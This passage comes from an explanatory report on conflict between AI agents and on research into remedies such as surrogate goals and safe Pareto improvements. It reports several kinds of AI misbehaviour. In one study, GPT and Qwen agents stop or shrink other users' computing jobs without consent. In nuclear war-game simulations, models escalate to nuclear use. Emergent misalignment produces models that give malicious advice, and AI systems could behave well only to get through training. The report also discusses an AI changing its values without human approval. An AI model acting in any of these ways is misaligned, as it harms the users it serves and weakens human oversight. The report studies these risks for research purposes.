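Later experiments address some of these gaps. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, mostly against each other. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline but rarely in open-ended games.

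No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. If that result holds more widely, better commitment devices may improve deterrence less than their supporters hope. However, every game ended with a winner, so the simulation was closer to a contest than to a negotiation from which both sides could gain. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate an accident.

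Everyday delegation is closer to what agents already do. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios. In these scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers competed to get fixes into a software release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people ordered food or booked trips together. The table shows results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, as the percentage of patients handled successfully. The agents in these teams could message each other.

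| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the food and travel scenarios, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. In most team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing a dish the user had asked for.

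A lower total is not conflict in the 2025 report's sense if the outcome merely favours some users over others, but many of these losses were waste. In larger teams sharing a computing budget, most agents never acted, and others spent tokens on jobs they did not finish. Much of the trouble also had little to do with clashing interests. Agents often placed an order before receiving a message about the request, and blocking checkout until they had read their messages fixed many failed runs. In the clinic, adding three instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent, even though each agent still served its own patient.

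Some agents behaved more aggressively in the budget scenarios. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so less than once per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so scoring runs on group welfare alone would have favoured it. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

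These results suggest that miscoordination is fading slowly, if at all. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) supports this with a simpler experiment. Nine agents chose between one resource that could serve six of them and another that could serve two. After they all saw evidence that the larger resource was working, all nine picked it in each of 24 runs with one model. Any one of them would have done better by switching, so conflicting interests did not cause the failure. The agents had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, which made it hard to split up between the two resources.

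The evidence on whether greater capability makes conflict worse is mixed. In the one-off dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues ran, where acting selfishly benefits the individual agent, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, but the newer models did not. In GovSim, where ruining the lake soon hurts everyone, the more capable models did better. Both results make sense if better reasoning mainly helps an agent see what is in its own interest, in which case whether the group benefits depends on the incentives.

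Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching over time to whichever models scored best. Average payoffs fell to 2% of the fully cooperative level when no mechanism supported cooperation, but rose to 99% or more with contracts, mediators or repeated play.

### How far researchers have tested the remedies

Hammond and colleagues want agents to be able to give each other incentives to cooperate, for example by paying for restraint. In early 2025 researchers had tried such methods only on fairly simple learning agents, with no real transfer to language models. Tewolde and colleagues have since filled part of that gap with an experiment in which language models proposed contracts with payments and voted on which one to use. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lists further tests of sanctions and elected leaders among language-model agents.

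Contracts require someone to enforce them and parties with something to transfer, and they cannot cover every situation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a proof that when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents achieve and what is best for the group. Agents can close this gap if they give weight to the group's welfare.

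Work on trust and transparency was also mostly theoretical in early 2025. Software agents could in principle read each other's code, or run a copy of another agent to see what it would do, but nobody had found a practical use for this. Researchers have since tested whether reputation helps language models cooperate, with weak results. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Giving the models more of the partner's history, including how its earlier partners had behaved, slightly reduced cooperation.

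*The Memory Curse* (2026) likewise found that longer memory can erode cooperation, though the effect varied greatly by model and game. In one game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 99% of the time when it saw three past rounds and never when it saw five. A reputation system will not help much if agents respond to its information this erratically.

Shared bargaining norms would address conflicts like the one over the warehouse, in which both sides would accept many rents but insist on different ones. If both agents accepted a principle such as splitting the gain equally, they would settle on $8,500. Economists have proposed many such principles, but Hammond and colleagues note that the idea of a single right solution is contentious, and they present the approach mainly as theory.

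The software-release scenarios in *Worse Together* come close to a test. When every Opus 5 agent knew the release manager's order of priority, the team achieved about 97% of the best possible value, compared with 81% without that knowledge. But a manager had imposed that order, whereas agents whose principals recognise no common authority would first have to agree on an order themselves.

Cooperative dispositions are traits such as patience or a dislike of inequality. Most of the early work on them used simple learning agents, but in 2024 Piatti and colleagues tried something similar with language models. When they told the agents what would happen to a shared resource if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, groups sustained it significantly longer. Researchers have since tried giving models a prosocial persona and training them on moral choices. Hammond and colleagues also suggest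 removing vengeful or zero-sum thinking from training data, and cite safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' instructions that leave no principal worse off.

Cooperative behavior can leave an agent's owner worse off. In Tewolde and colleagues' games without a mechanism, the more cooperative GPT-4o earned less on average than it would have if every agent had defected. When the researchers simulated users switching to better-scoring models, GPT-4o lost all its users.

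## Why CLR puts conflict first, and where the two programs differ

Hammond and colleagues cite safe Pareto improvements as one remedy among many, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) makes them one of its two main lines of research because CLR judges conflict mainly by the suffering it could cause.

CLR defines an s-risk as a risk of events that cause suffering in amounts that are significant relative to the expected future suffering that people can influence. It adopted this wording after it began posting Clifton's agenda. A reader had pointed out that the earlier definition seemed to cover a future in which people settle many planets and live there much as they do on Earth, and the reader was not sure that this would be a catastrophe.

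S-risks could come about through malevolence, accident or conflict. CLR's case for starting with conflict is based on how threats work. An extortionist has reason to threaten whatever the target cares about most, which might be its own property or survival if it is selfish, but could be the prevention of suffering if it cares about the welfare of others. The extortionist might then threaten to create suffering deliberately. When a threat works, the victim loses only what it concedes, but threateners sometimes follow through because the two sides misjudged each other or locked themselves into incompatible positions. More powerful AI systems could create more suffering by following through.

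This danger remains even if AI systems are aligned. If an AI system controls valuable resources and acts on human preferences, another system could try to extort it by threatening to violate those preferences, for example by killing people. Tobias Baumann made this point in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

The agenda ranked s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected, and suggested that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Conflict can give an AI a motive to cause suffering, which most stories about AI accidents lack. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them for their resources but would gain little from making them suffer. An agent making a threat, however, gains leverage because its target hates the threatened outcome. Any estimate of how often powerful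 agents would make such threats and then fail to settle is guesswork. The agenda's main precedent, the Cold War, shows that threats can endanger civilization, but it ended without either side carrying out the worst of them.

### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it the following year. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If Alice refuses to pay and the extortionist makes it, she is still alive.

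Suppose a rival demands $10,000 from a firm and threatens to spend $5,000 on a smear campaign that would cost the firm $100,000. The firm's AI agent pays nine times in ten. On average the firm loses $9,000 in payments and $10,000 from smear campaigns, or $19,000 in total. The rival receives $9,000 and spends $500, for an average gain of $8,500.

Now the firm makes its agent care as much about the rival burning $5,000 as about the smear campaign. The rival threatens to burn the money, and the agent still pays nine times in ten. The rival's average gain is still $8,500, but the firm's average loss falls to $9,000 because the firm isn't harmed when the rival burns money. Surrogate goals do not prevent the extortion itself.

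This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties instruct their representatives that leaves no party worse off. It is "safe" because this holds however the bargaining would have gone. The firm does not need to know how often its agent would have paid. At any rate of payment, the new instruction would leave the rival's gain unchanged, and it would reduce the firm's loss whenever the agent sometimes refuses.

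Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives simulated war as another example. In the earlier example of two states disputing a territory, war was worth 0.5 to state A and 0.3 to state B when neither gained by striking first. If talks fail and the states honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting, A can expect 0.6 and B 0.4, because neither suffers the losses of a real war. The loser of the simulation must still give up the territory, so the states need to commit credibly to honouring the result.

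An ordinary settlement is harder to reach when the parties disagree about what would happen without one. In the game of Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to a coin toss over who has to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by replacing the game with a milder one that has the same structure.

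| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | -9, -9 | -2, -2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Each player's best reply to each choice stays the same, so both have reason to choose as before. Neither does worse in any outcome. To produce the new payoffs, the players each write down "dare" or "swerve", having committed in advance to what they will do for each pair of answers. In this version of the game, the second player can also concede outright, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives back 3, leaving them with 5 and 3.

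Such improvements do not exist in every game. In simulations of randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found them much more often when players could pay each other. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could now bargain over how to divide the gains.

### What could go wrong

A surrogate goal protects the firm only if the rival accepts the substitute. The rival has to believe that the agent cares about burned money, and burning it must not cost the rival more than the smear campaign would. DiGiovanni suggests that a target could compensate a doubtful threatener by giving in just as readily to a somewhat cheaper surrogate threat. But Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in practice neither side may know exactly how attractive the two threats are.

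The scheme can also fail if either side bargains differently because of it. If the rival raised its demand above about $21,100 and the agent still paid nine times in ten, the firm would lose more than without the surrogate goal. If the agent refused more often because refusal was now harmless, the rival would lose and might go back to the original threat. DiGiovanni therefore proposes participation independence, a condition under which each party demands what it would have demanded if the other had not joined the scheme.

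*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines the separate question of whether agents would choose to join, using programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants choose among three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. The researchers let the assistants make the same demands but fall back on the third time if the demands clash.

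They proved that each player would prefer a program willing to renegotiate in this way, as long as the player expects others not to punish that willingness. The result also assumes that programs can verify how other programs would have behaved in different circumstances. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda treats both assumptions as open problems.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They used 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in equally often to both. Their most reliable method used three separate prompts. The first asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, the second had it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and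 the third asked for a response to the rewritten version. The third prompt did not mention surrogate goals, since a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in.

This method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) both matched the original responses far better than a single prompt did. The three-step method had fewer side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The experiment also tested only the target's side, so it does not show whether a threatener would accept the substitute. Oesterheld and colleagues also note that equivalent responses can be hard to define. For example, a firm can answer a smear campaign with positive advertising, but there is no obvious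 counterpart when the threat is to burn money.

### What each program counts

Cooperative AI and CLR share much of their game theory, several remedies and some of their people. DiGiovanni and colleagues presented their 2024 paper as cooperative AI research. In March 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* featured a seminar on safe Pareto improvements by Nathaniel Sauerberg, a former CLR summer fellow. Clifton defined cooperation failures, the subject of his agenda, as potentially catastrophic inefficiencies, which is close to the 2025 report's definition of conflict.

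However, the two programs have different reasons for caring about these failures. The 2025 report defines them by how well the outcome meets the objectives of the agents involved, while CLR sets its priorities by how much suffering results, whoever experiences it. The table applies each standard to three invented cases. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not statements by either group.

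| Outcome | Conflict by the 2025 definition? | Serious by CLR's measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Competing agents exhaust a fishery they all depend on | Yes | No, unless it leads to suffering on a vast scale |
| Two AI systems make an efficient deal that causes vast suffering to outsiders | No | Yes |
| An AI system carries out a threat to create vast suffering | Yes | Yes |

The deal could still count as collusion under the 2025 report if people wanted the two systems to compete. Counting the victims as parties would not necessarily make the deal a conflict, because the outcome would still be on the Pareto frontier if sparing them made either AI system worse off.

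Safe Pareto improvements have the same limitation, because they guarantee only that the bargaining parties do no worse. If two AI systems avoid a war and then use the resources they saved for projects that cause suffering, both gain by their own standards, but an s-risk may become more likely. For CLR, the value of such an improvement therefore depends partly on what the parties would do with their gains.

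The programs also differ over agents' preferences. The 2020 paper took them as given, while CLR wants to keep AI systems from becoming spiteful. This difference has narrowed since Hammond and colleagues included cooperative dispositions among their remedies. CLR also gives more weight to rare, extreme harms, where the hypothesis that broad cooperative competence is beneficial is most open to doubt.

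### The dispute over priority

When CLR posted its agenda, a commenter asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals. Clifton replied that it changes which AI safety problems come first. It also draws attention to possible harms from alignment work, such as a "near miss", in which an attempt to give an AI human values goes slightly wrong and produces something very bad. But Clifton had tried to choose directions that people who do not focus on s-risks would also value.

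Rohin Shah thought the agenda made sense for someone who believes that s-risks are far worse than extinction. Shah saw few plausible routes to vast suffering, and thought the most plausible were conflict and threats being carried out. For people who think s-risks are worse than extinction but not overwhelmingly so, Shah expected other technical safety research to do more good, because an AI that does not care about people seemed more likely and easier to address.

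Another commenter objected that parts of the agenda are useful under many moral views. For example, many safety proposals keep a human involved, so it matters when people will believe an AI's commitments. Shah agreed that the work had some use for other purposes and revised the original comment, but still would not have recommended it to people with other priorities.

The disagreement depends on both values and probabilities. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year of alignment research would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000, while a year of conflict research would reduce the chance of an s-risk by 1 in 100,000. Conflict research would do more good only if the s-risk were more than 100 times as bad as extinction. Someone who believed it was that bad could still reject the agenda because they doubted the estimate for conflict research. Clifton's later doubts about work on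 s-risks would also apply to that estimate.

### Whether the work helps if alignment fails

In 2022, Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni set out two conditions that must hold for technical work on conflict to be worth doing in addition to alignment research. The first is that highly capable AI systems sometimes fail to avoid conflict even when it harms them. The second is that alignment is either not enough to prevent conflict that the systems' overseers would reject, or not needed to reduce conflict.

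An aligned AI could usually ask its overseers before taking a drastic step. But it might misunderstand their preferences when a catastrophe has left them unable to answer, or it might already have unintentionally distorted those preferences. Design choices fixed early on might also leave it unable to make or verify the commitments needed for peace. The three acknowledged that aligned AI assistants could later do much of the research on these problems, and recommended giving low priority to questions that can wait.

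If alignment fails, developers will struggle to control the details of how an AI bargains, but according to the 2022 argument, they might still influence whether it comes to enjoy harming others. Suppose developers train two AI systems together and repeatedly keep whichever scores higher. Each system can then succeed by lowering the other's score, so training may favour spite, whatever other goals the systems acquire. Developers could remove this pressure by not rewarding the systems for beating each other, but they would have to do so before an AI starts behaving well merely to get through training.

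The argument is plausible because it does not require developers to predict an AI's exact goals. Its weak point is the assumption that an early disposition will last through later training and carry over to new situations.

Safe Pareto improvements might help with misaligned systems because a misaligned AI also loses from a destructive war, so it could want such an improvement out of self-interest. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni therefore sees no clear incentive for a misaligned AI to sabotage research on these improvements.

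### CLR's work in 2025 and 2026

Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director when Clifton stepped down in January 2025. Taylor left that August, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* had listed three possible subjects for that research: the personas that language models develop, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and AI assistance with strategy research. CLR chose personas, although studying interacting models would have been closer to the Cooperative AI Foundation's main concerns.

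CLR describes a persona as a collection of traits that tend to occur together. Its researchers helped discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its wider character. In the original experiment, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. This supports the idea that training can produce malicious traits nobody intended, and suggests that developers may find it hard to predict which training will do so.

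According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), researchers also investigated whether training models on zero-sum games makes them more spiteful in general. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund this work, which directly tests part of the 2022 argument. CLR had not published the results by the time of the review.

CLR's work on personas extends beyond conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) also covers AI systems that might create suffering for other reasons, such as sadism or a desire to punish. The agenda shifts the emphasis from measuring dangerous traits to understanding and steering how they emerge. If an AI does end up misaligned, CLR would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious. CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk.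 If that is right, Shah's objection applies less to this work than to the original agenda.

CLR's other main subject is still safe Pareto improvements. CLR published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026, after a workshop in February. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use these improvements by default, but worries that early decisions by people or AI systems could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

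The agenda includes plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements, study when agents would accept the improvements, and prepare for AI systems to do more of the research. It also includes a proposal to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort. Since DiGiovanni already considers adoption likely, the case for the work depends on the remaining chance that adoption fails and on how much harm the work would prevent.

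By summer 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had published a brief report on its first tests and was building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported that a shortage of people was holding this research back. CLR planned a four-week online course for August to find more researchers. Six of its eight summer fellows were working on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader s-risk strategy. CLR was also narrowing its persona work to malevolent traits.
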